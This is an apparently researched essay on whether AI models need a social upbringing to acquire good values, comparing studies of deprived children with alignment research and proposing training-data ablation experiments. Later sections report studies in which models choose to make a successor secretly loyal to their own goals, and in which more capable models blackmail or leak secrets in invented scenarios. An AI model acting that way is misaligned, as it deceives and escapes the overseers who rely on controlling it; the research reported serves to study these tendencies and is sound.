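Some people who want safer AI already cite isolated monkeys and deprived children as evidence. The AI Horizons Institute's *Neuro- and Developmental-Inspired AI White Paper* (2025), from the University of Rochester, criticises developers for teaching language models good behaviour only at the end of training, as a patch. It proposes building in an artificial counterpart of the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes where damage can cause compulsive behaviour and a loss of sympathy. It adds that design alone is not enough, because monkeys raised in isolation cannot interact with others and mutilate their young, and orphans raised in isolation more often have autism symptoms and disinhibited social engagement as adults. It concludes that a generative AI "needs to be raised in a social environment".

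The evidence about orphans comes from the adult follow-up of the ERA children. Those children lived in crowded institutions, not in isolation, and neither outcome the white paper mentions measures values. The monkeys are a better example of isolation, but those that spent six months alone recovered nearly all the social behaviour tested once they had younger monkeys for company.

The proposed upbringing is also odd. An existing language model would act as a surrogate parent, talking with the new model while it is "awake", and the new model would absorb memories of these conversations while "asleep". But the surrogate parent never had such an upbringing. If it behaves well enough to teach the new model, a model can evidently learn to behave fairly well without one. If it doesn't, it is a bad parent for the new model. It could still present good examples despite its flaws, but a well-chosen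 set of texts might do that just as well.

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik makes an argument about AI alignment that does not depend on evidence from deprived children. Alignment means making an AI's goals agree with people's, and Gopnik points out that parents, grandparents and teachers have always faced a version of this problem. They raise independent beings who share most of their values but can also reject them. She argues that an AI that simply served people's goals would run into problems, because people often don't know what they want (she scrolls through the news when she would rather be writing) and because an intelligent system must sometimes change its goals when the world changes. Carers pass on old values while giving children a protected place to try out new ones.

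The confounders in orphanage studies do not weaken Gopnik's argument, but she says little about mechanism. She writes that carers "somehow" accomplish their task, and an engineer would need to know how they do it. She wrote when GPT-3 was still an impressive language model, and she suggests only that thinking about care might help.

In *Moral Education of AI*, the psychologist Hayes makes the bolder claim that we will have to raise a moral AI the way we raise moral humans. He says people think better when others treat them as whole people, and asks why that would not hold for a system "trained on almost everything humans have ever written". The answer depends on what children bring to their upbringing that an AI may lack.

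### The steps between a child and an AI

Written out in full, the argument from deprived children makes four claims:

1. Deprived children have a deficit in what they value, and not only in what they can do.
2. Missing social input caused that deficit.
3. Social input works on something in the child that the AI also has.
4. Giving the AI similar input would therefore have a similar effect.

Studies of children can support only the claims about the deficit and its cause. Even perfect evidence from them would not show that an AI resembles a child in the relevant way. Their evidence on values is also modest, since foster care in Bucharest lowered callousness scores in boys but did not significantly change the average across both sexes.

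The word "needs" adds the claim that nothing except a social upbringing would work. That does not follow even if the four claims are true. For example, a calculator can do long division without the years of teaching a child needs.

### Why kind treatment works on a child

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, compares the idea of raising an AI in a loving family to a mistake in a science fiction story. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through solid objects. The captain removes the lever that controls this power and takes it home, expecting it to work on his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to raise an AI this way are making the same mistake. Kind treatment affects a child because evolution built children with machinery that responds to it, and this machinery isn't visible the way the treatment is.

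He adds that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather must be able to grow the coat, detect the cold, and connect the two. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind if people treat it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind regardless. This argument is persuasive for systems that engineers design piece by piece, but it is less clearly true of systems that learn, because training might produce the conditional response without anyone planning it.

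The studies of children cannot show whether care alone produces concern for others or whether an inborn readiness to respond is also needed, because all the children had human brains. Suppose that care varies from 0 to 1, and that a child in an institution gets 0.2 and a child in a family gets 0.8. Concern for others might equal 100 × care, or it might equal 100 × care × drive, where drive is the strength of the inborn readiness, which is 1 in these children and 0 in an AI without it. Both formulas give 20 and 80 for the children, but for such an AI with care of 0.8, the first gives 80 and the second gives 0.

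| | Child in institution | Child in family | AI with little care | AI with much care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 × care** | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| **100 × care × drive** | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas fit the data on the children exactly but give completely different predictions for the AI. Randomizing the care would not help distinguish them. Researchers could make some progress by testing whether care has less effect on children who seem to respond weakly to other people from birth, but even those children probably have some of the drive.

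*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a dialogue with the blogger Scott Alexander about artificial general intelligence, uses the example of a child punished for stealing. The child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught", and most people end up with at least some real aversion to stealing. Alexander asks whether an AI with the same structure and experiences would too. Yudkowsky replies that people do not get their morals from reward and punishment alone. He suggests that our ancestors already predicted other people by imagining themselves in their place, and that evolution needed only a small addition to make them feel what they imagined, as when we wince at someone else dropping a rock on their foot. He suggests this empathy made it easier to work out what others would like and to earn favours in return.

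Yudkowsky estimates how much inborn wiring the brain can have. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which comes to 750 megabytes. He discards 90 per cent as junk and assigns a tenth of the rest to wiring the brain, leaving 7.5 megabytes. Both percentages are guesses. Several readers of the dialogue instead concluded from the figure that engineers could write that much structure into an AI's code if they knew what it was. The objection to raising an AI is then that nobody has yet supplied this wiring, rather than that a machine could never have it.

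Some of the evidence for inborn social machinery is also weaker than it looks. People do badly on a logic puzzle about numbers and colours on cards, but much better when the same puzzle is about catching under-age drinkers. Yudkowsky sees this as evidence of an inborn ability to detect cheats. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies in the comments that people may simply find the drinking rule familiar, and predicts that they would do equally well with a rule about not touching a hot stove. A language model of the time failed the card puzzle in all ten attempts but solved the hot stove version in nine out of ten. Familiarity can evidently produce this pattern in a system that evolution did not shape. But the model had learned from text written by people, so if people do have the inborn ability, the model may have picked up some of its effects from their writing.

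### Byrnes on drives and learning

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of what the machinery might be. In his account, the learning part of the brain, mainly the cortex, acquires concepts and plans from experience. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that make some things rewarding and others unpleasant. For example, a person may be born with something that makes a friend's happiness feel good once they have learned what a friend is.

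In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the wish for others to like and admire us is innate. Small children want admiration even when it brings them nothing else. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks thinks highly of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a great deal, and it may be almost absent in some psychopaths. Byrnes thinks this pattern is more typical of a drive like hunger than of a learned strategy.

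These arguments are reasonable, but none is decisive. All children depend on adults, so children everywhere could learn that approval tends to bring food and comfort, and keep wanting it out of habit. Some could learn this more thoroughly than others. Learning is a harder way to explain Byrnes's evidence that groups of cells in the hypothalamus control social reactions in rodents, but that evidence is not about admiration.

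He also has a guess about how an inborn circuit could recognise something as abstract as another person's feelings. Brain activity for "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with activity for "my stomach is getting punched", so watching the punch sends the steering part a weak version of the same signal. Other circuits can then react to it, though not necessarily with kindness, since envy and pleasure at a rival's pain would begin with the same signal. An AI could therefore be very good at recognising distress and still have no reason to relieve it.

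*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) names two drives that an AI might need. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and it leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful. In the comments on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025), Byrnes says that both drives are probably very weak in sociopaths.

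Byrnes has also remarked that people with weak or unusual social drives can be intelligent and competent. This fits the finding that psychopathic traits have almost no relation to general mental ability. An AI's competence is therefore no evidence that it has social drives, and a developer who wants only a useful system has little reason to add them.

If Byrnes is right, parents have less influence than the upbringing argument assumes. He writes in the comments on the dialogue that a parent can withhold dessert now and then, but if a child enjoys defiant thoughts, the child's own brain may reward them hundreds of times a day. He reads the research on heredity as showing that ordinary differences between parents have little effect on what their children are like as adults. This does not contradict the evidence from Romania, because he is discussing the normal range of parenting and the institutions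 were far outside it. Unlike parents, developers can choose what the AI finds rewarding, but they cannot reliably see what it is thinking, so they may reward the wrong thoughts.

Even an AI with human drives might turn out differently from a child. Byrnes points out that these drives have always worked in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. People recognise one another partly by faces, voices and touch, and an AI that relied on different signs might sympathise with teddy bears or fail to sympathise with people. An AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should discourage that, but Byrnes worries that people stay honest partly because they might get caught, and a very powerful AI might never face that risk. He gives arguments on both sides without settling the question. A child grows up small and dependent among adults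 who can usually tell when it is lying, and no study of children shows what the same upbringing would do without that imbalance.

### The case for learned values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think that much less is inborn. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, summarises their view in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They describe values as "shards", meaning influences on decisions that particular situations activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person generally tends to seek out and please friends.

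This gives the claim about deprived children a possible mechanism. A child nobody smiles at has few chances to form such a shard, even if the rest of the brain works well. But the example begins with a reward centre that already responds to a smile. Pope and Turner accept that inborn reward circuits exist, but argue that they are crude and that experience builds the complicated values on top. They therefore disagree with Byrnes about how much is inborn, though he agrees that people learn their concepts during their lives. An AI without the crude circuits would respond to a smile as it would to any other image.

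Critics have criticized the theory's account of people. *The heritability of human values* objects that it revives the idea of the mind as a blank slate, but concedes that every credible version of that idea allows for some instincts. *Shard theory*, an essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, finds that its emphasis on context resembles well-known kinds of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory neglects the influence of higher-level thinking.

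In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri goes further than Pope and Turner by directly defending upbringing for AI. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the underlying hardware and algorithms. To predict what a language model will write about ancient Rome, he recommends reading about ancient Rome rather than studying the model's internal numbers. He also expects capable minds to resemble one another, because image-recognition networks tend to develop similar detectors for curves and other features. He reasons that values may converge too, since they are made out of concepts. He thinks that if octopuses had invented modern AI, they would first have needed to cooperate on a huge scale and would have ended up with fairly human values. He concludes that the job of alignment researchers is to be good parents.

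The example about Rome shows that models get their knowledge from data, which few people dispute, but knowing what people value is different from valuing it. The octopuses would have learned to cooperate with other octopuses, but that doesn't guarantee how they would treat anyone else. Viteri admits that a civilization devoted to making paperclips might cooperate very well internally, and he leaves the link between cooperation and human values for later work. He also expects that AI could become powerful enough to kill people before it becomes wise.

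Byrnes replied to Viteri that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri answered that he was talking about AI, Byrnes described a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It has the same home as a child but learns only chess. Children play with other children because they want to. If the AI doesn't want to play, its childhood is not like a child's, and if it does, its programmers must have built in something that made it want to.

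He made the same point about hunger. Suppose developers train an AI to predict what it will see and hear next, and also give it an internal signal meaning "I am hungry". The signal does not help it predict other people's words, so it will learn to ignore the signal. It may say it is hungry when a person in the same scene would, but never because of its own state.

Viteri answered that the programmers might need to contribute little. They could let a model act, train it to predict what it observes next, and let it learn that playing with others makes its surroundings more predictable. Byrnes objected that the model could make its observations even more predictable by breaking its own sensors. He also denied that ordinary prediction training teaches a model to steer events at all. For example, the letter A in the training text might be followed by B and then ten random letters 99.9 per cent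 of the time, and by eleven Cs the other 0.1 per cent. A model that steered toward predictable text would write C after A. An ordinary text predictor will almost always write B, because B is more likely. Viteri accepted that his proposal was not standard training and that his prediction about it might be wrong.

Byrnes has the stronger argument. An environment can bring up a learner only when something determines what the learner will take from it, and Viteri's light shaping is an attempt to supply that. But Byrnes conceded that a different approach, training an AI to imitate a great many children, might well produce something that behaves like a child.

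### Imitation without a childhood

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), on artificial superintelligence, argues that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and that they are not ruthless because most people are not. Children do not learn this way. A language model can output the word it predicts, but a child who predicts what someone will say must separately work out how to move their own mouth to make the sound.

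A model can act considerately without having had carers or, as far as anyone knows, the drives that make care effective. This is the most serious problem for the claim that an AI needs a social upbringing. Byrnes notes that language models also show signs of wanting approval. Some researchers find this encouraging, while others think the behaviour is fake or will break down as models become more powerful.

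Byrnes expects trouble when AI systems get more of their ability from pursuing goals by trial and error and less from imitation. One reader objected that developers already use a growing amount of trial-and-error training, so Byrnes should be less sure that imitation explains today's abilities. If this training weakens the effects of imitation, a developer might want to give an AI system something like a social drive after all, but studies of orphanages would not show how.

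### What carries over from the studies of children

The methods for separating causes are more useful to AI researchers than the findings about children, and three of them apply almost unchanged:

- Researchers should distinguish a missing value from a missing ability. The toddlers who did not return a dropped spoon were behind in language, and a model that gives a cruel answer may have misunderstood the question. A good test would check understanding separately and make the considerate choice cost the model something it is trying to achieve.
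- They should compare models that differ in only one respect. The Rochester plan would change a model's architecture, memory and upbringing together, so if the result were kinder, nobody would know why. Building four versions, with and without the artificial brain area and with and without the conversations, would separate those two causes in the way the Jamaican trial separated food and play.
- They should expect one missing input to cause broad damage. Children in the St. Petersburg homes grew faster when their care improved, although nobody had changed their rations. In the same way, taking social text out of a model's training could harm its general ability as well as its behaviour towards people.

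The numerical results from studies of deprived children do not apply to AI systems. The Bucharest researchers reported the effects of foster care in standard deviations, which measure how much children differ from one another, and there is no natural population of AI systems to provide an equivalent. Sensitive ages cannot be converted either, because a month of a baby's life does not correspond to any particular amount of training. The order of a model's training data might matter, but researchers would have to test that on models.

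AI models also lack hunger and stress hormones, which makes some experiments easier because researchers don't have to rule out iron deficiency or excess cortisol as causes of a model's bad behavior. But if comfort helps children mainly by keeping their stress systems working properly, that benefit would not carry over to a model without a stress system. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable reports that researchers at the University of Southern California suggested AI may need a built-in sense of personal vulnerability. An AI with that sense might respond to care, but it could also behave worse, since fear makes some children more aggressive.

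The least safe assumption is that learning from what people have written resembles being cared for by them. In the Bucharest trial, the aspect of care that best accounted for the boys' lower callousness was how well adults responded to their distress. A model learning to predict text gets no such response, because the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. In later training, people rate the model's answers, so the feedback does depend on what it produces, but a rating is closer to a teacher's mark than to comfort. No study of deprived children has covered a language model's combination of an enormous amount of conversation to learn from and nobody looking after it. Deaf children whose parents cannot sign are closer to the opposite case, since they often have affection but very little conversation.

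## Testing missing training data against general capability loss in AI models

Researchers can train two copies of a language model on text that differs in one respect, then compare the results. Ethics committees would not allow the equivalent experiment on children, such as raising one of two identical twins without company. AI researchers use "ablation" to mean removing one component of a model, or one kind of its training data, to see what changes.

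A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. A model first learns about people from pretraining text, so that text is the natural thing to change to test the effects of missing data, although neither stage closely resembles childhood.

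### The matched design

Suppose a tenth of a model's training text is about how people treat one another, such as apologies, quarrels and moral advice, and researchers suspect the model needs this text. They would train four versions of the model on equal amounts of text.

| Model | Training text |
|---|---|
| **Full data** | The whole collection |
| **Social text removed** | Neutral text, such as manuals and chemistry, replaces the social tenth |
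| **Random text removed** | The same neutral text replaces a tenth chosen at random |
| **Social text restored late** | The whole collection, with all the social text at the end |

Researchers would train each version of the model several times, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance. They would also test the models before and after post-training, because post-training might supply some of what pretraining left out.

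The tests would need to measure three things separately: general ability, such as mathematics and reading; understanding of people, such as working out who is upset and why; and what the model chooses when being considerate means giving something up, such as points in a game. The next table gives the result each explanation predicts, compared with the full-data model.

| Explanation | Social text removed | Random text removed | Social text restored late |
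|---|---|---|---|
| **Values depend on social text** | Worse choices, normal ability | No change | No change |
| **Values depend on social text early on** | Worse choices, normal ability | No change | Worse choices |
| **Social text only teaches understanding** | Worse choices where the model misreads people | No change | No change |
| **Losing varied text lowers ability** | Worse choices and ability | Worse choices and ability | No change |

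If the model's values did not depend on social text, and it still understood people, every version would make the same choices.

Removing social text might damage both a model's choices and its general ability more than removing random text would, because stories and arguments may teach reasoning as well as concern for others. That result would be harder to interpret. Researchers could address this by training a smaller model on the full data, choosing its size so that its ability was equally low. If the smaller model made considerate choices, low ability could not be the whole reason for the other model's bad ones. This is safer than adjusting for a child's IQ, because the researchers would set the level of ability themselves.

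### Removing and adding text about AI

The closest existing experiment changed text about AI systems rather than text about people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training text about AI that misbehaves, in science fiction and research on AI risk. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, which made up 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, and repeated other documents to keep the total the same. For others, they kept everything and added about 1 per cent more text, in machine-written documents where AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly.

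They then gave the models questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. The last column is for models that the researchers told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
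| **Unchanged** | 45 | 34 |
| **AI discussion removed** | 31 | 28 |
| **Badly behaved AI added throughout** | 51 | 21 |
| **Badly behaved AI added only at the end** | 74 | 43 |
| **Well-behaved AI added throughout** | 9 | 9 |
| **Well-behaved AI added only at the end** | 1 | 9 |

General ability cannot explain these differences. On seven ability tests after post-training, the model without AI discussion averaged 48 per cent and the unchanged model averaged 49 per cent. The model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout averaged 45 per cent, yet it made far better choices.

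Guessing is a more serious rival explanation. The unchanged model chose badly 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so choosing by position pulls a score towards 50 per cent. For most prompts, the models picked the first answer between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A bias of that size would account for about 4 points of the 14-point gap between the unchanged model and the one without AI discussion. The rest could be a real effect of the missing text.

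On a personality test, guessing had the opposite effect. The model trained without AI discussion scored higher than the unchanged model on negative traits, including psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to random, and random answers score fairly high on this test. A researcher who used only the personality test might have concluded that the missing text had made the model callous.

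Of the experiments, this one comes closest to measuring a value, because its questions are about what the model would do rather than about facts. But the model gives up nothing by choosing an answer, so the test is more like a questionnaire than a dictator game. The models may also have learned what people expect an AI assistant to do, which doesn't require any concern for people. The added documents had little effect on ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness.

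The added documents also resembled the test, since the researchers wrote thousands of them for each of 2,671 questions. On 1,503 other questions, for which they had written none, the documents about well-behaved AI still reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent, so the model had not simply memorized answers. Fiction worked much less well. In one attempt, the researchers rewrote old novels to include a kind AI character, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. They suggest that too much of each story was about plot and scenery. The result makes it seem less likely that good company in stories will be enough to give a model good values.

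The experiment had no model trained with random text removed. The model without AI discussion read 453.5 billion different tokens of main pretraining text instead of 500 billion, and it read some documents more than once. Its ability barely changed, so the repetition probably did little harm. A bigger weakness is that the researchers trained each version only once, because a full run costs about $35,000. The difference between 45 and 9 per cent is too large to dismiss easily, but some of the smaller differences might not appear if the training were repeated.

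### Removing knowledge and adding abuse

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text from the training data could keep a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. Their models were the same size as those in the AI-discussion experiment and were trained on the same amount of text. The strongest filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. In another version, the researchers replaced the documents removed from the final stage with harmless ones that used similar scientific terms, to keep the amount of science about the same. This matches the unfiltered data better than repeating the remaining documents would.

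The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well as before on general knowledge, common sense and reading. They still lacked most of the missing knowledge after 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. However, they could use a passage containing the answer when given one, so they lacked the knowledge but not the ability to reason with it.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original questions, where guessing would score 25. To make the test measure knowledge, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A moral test with similar clues could make a model that was only good at tests look considerate.

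O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusiveness. The results on AI discussion partly contradict this, because removing such discussion did reduce bad choices, although adding good examples reduced them much more.

The clearest conflict between behaviour and ability involves abusive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least abuse but were also the worst at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether this loss matters later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent. They trained each version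 twice.

The model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text scored 50 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41 for the model trained only on clean text. But its abuse was easier to remove. After the researchers trained both models to prefer polite answers, the 4chan model scored 27 and the clean model 39. When they instead made a small adjustment to the models' internal activity during writing, the 4chan model scored 16 and the clean model 36, with almost no loss of general language skill. The researchers attribute this to the 4chan model having formed a clearer internal representation of abuse, which made the abuse easier to suppress.

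This experiment measured a behaviour (producing abuse) and an ability (recognising it), but not values, since a model may produce abuse because it is imitating a forum. The design also has the opposite weakness to replacing removed text, because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and let the total vary. The models trained on 4chan data therefore received up to 25.7 billion tokens, instead of 20.1 billion. Training another model on extra clean text would have shown whether any additional text has the same effect.

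### Safety scores that rise with ability

Comparing models from different companies raises a problem much like the one IQ raises in studies of deprived children. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced these to one capability score per model, much as psychologists derive a general intelligence score from several tests. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the test results. The researchers then checked how closely it correlated with scores on tests that developers use to measure safety.

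| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| **TruthfulQA** | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in adventure games | −0.50 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −0.67 |

The mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams also correlate at about 0.82. A developer could therefore raise a model's ETHICS score just by making the model more capable, and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure ability, but that tests of what a model tends to do may not.

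Like the story questions that children with Down syndrome found hard, a test of moral knowledge can give a low score to someone who cares. It can also give a high score to an intelligent psychopath.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. The companies with the most capable models may also put the most work into safety. If so, adjusting for capability would remove some of the benefit of that work from the scores. Adjusting for a child's IQ raises the same problem, but researchers can change a model's training text directly instead of relying on the correlation.

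Later studies support the warning but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave 56 tests to 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to scores on other tests of the same trait. In one bias question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

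Desai and colleagues also found that how researchers score a test can matter more than its subject. Tests scored by another language model tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In one test, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Capability, measured by a general knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with overall accuracy on this task, but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had results for only nine models, so small samples can be as misleading here as in studies of children.

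Models' choices have a weaker or even negative correlation with capability. In Wang and colleagues' study, more capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in invented scenarios (the correlation between capability and avoiding such acts was −0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take harmful actions, found almost no correlation between capability and safety (0.10). The matched design should therefore use models' choices as its main outcome.

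### Early training and lasting harm

The version with social text restored late would test whether timing matters, as it seems to for some deprived children. Researchers have found critical periods, when a temporary lack of normal input does permanent harm, in artificial networks, which have no biological clock. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports experiments on networks trained to recognise objects in small photographs. The researchers blurred the photographs at first, as a cataract would, and then gave every network 160 further passes through the sharp originals. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never reached normal accuracy, and in the worst cases made about three times as many errors as a normal one.

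Replacing the photographs with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, although noise contains no information about objects. Achille and colleagues explain that a network can learn nothing about photographs from noise, so it has less to unlearn. A network trained on blurred photographs learns to expect no fine detail. It comes to rely on its upper layers, which handle whole shapes, and the middle layers that should have learned about detail remain underdeveloped even after the blur is removed. Similarly, raising animals in the dark can prolong the critical period for vision, so the damage is less severe than when they grow up in the light with defective sight.

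Turning the photographs upside down did no lasting harm, because the edges and textures were still there and the network only had to rearrange what it had learned about them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that much simpler networks also have critical periods, which depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies had placed these periods early in training but had not established exactly when they occur, and proposes a way to identify them.

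Children in institutions usually received distorted social input rather than none. A baby whose caregivers keep changing and rarely answer its cries may learn that adults are interchangeable and that crying is useless. Those lessons could be harder to correct than having learned nothing, and they would fit the mistrust that adoptees showed in the trust game. But experiments on a network that sorts photographs can only provide hypotheses about children.

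Language models have not consistently shown the same pattern. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues trained models on two languages, either together or one after the other, with the same amount of each. People find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but the models learned it as well or better when it came late. They also forgot their first language, which adults seldom do. The models showed human-like effects only when the researchers began penalizing changes to the parameters partway through training.

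*Lost but not erased* (2026) reached a different conclusion with speech models. It simulated children who are adopted abroad and stop hearing their first language, and it argues that critical periods can arise without any biological timetable, because a network must keep its statistical foundations stable. The two results may be compatible. The sounds of a language are basic features that later learning builds on, like the edges in a photograph. Written vocabulary and grammar may be easier to rearrange. Moral text is probably more like vocabulary and grammar, in which case restoring it late should work.

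The experiment on AI discussion partly supports this. Adding documents about well-behaved AI only at the end took less than a tenth as many tokens as adding them throughout, and the models did equally well after post-training. Early exposure to bad examples did no lasting harm. After post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout made fewer bad choices than the unchanged model, while the model given them only at the end made more. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as Li and colleagues found with abuse.

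False text has sometimes harmed language models less than missing text. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models rewritten biology papers full of errors, the models' scores on the dangerous questions often rose, perhaps because the models still learned from the papers what biology is about. To test whether distorted social input does more lasting harm than missing input, researchers could add a fifth version to the matched design, trained first on misleading accounts of how people treat one another and later on accurate ones. They would compare it with the version trained on nothing about the subject until the end.
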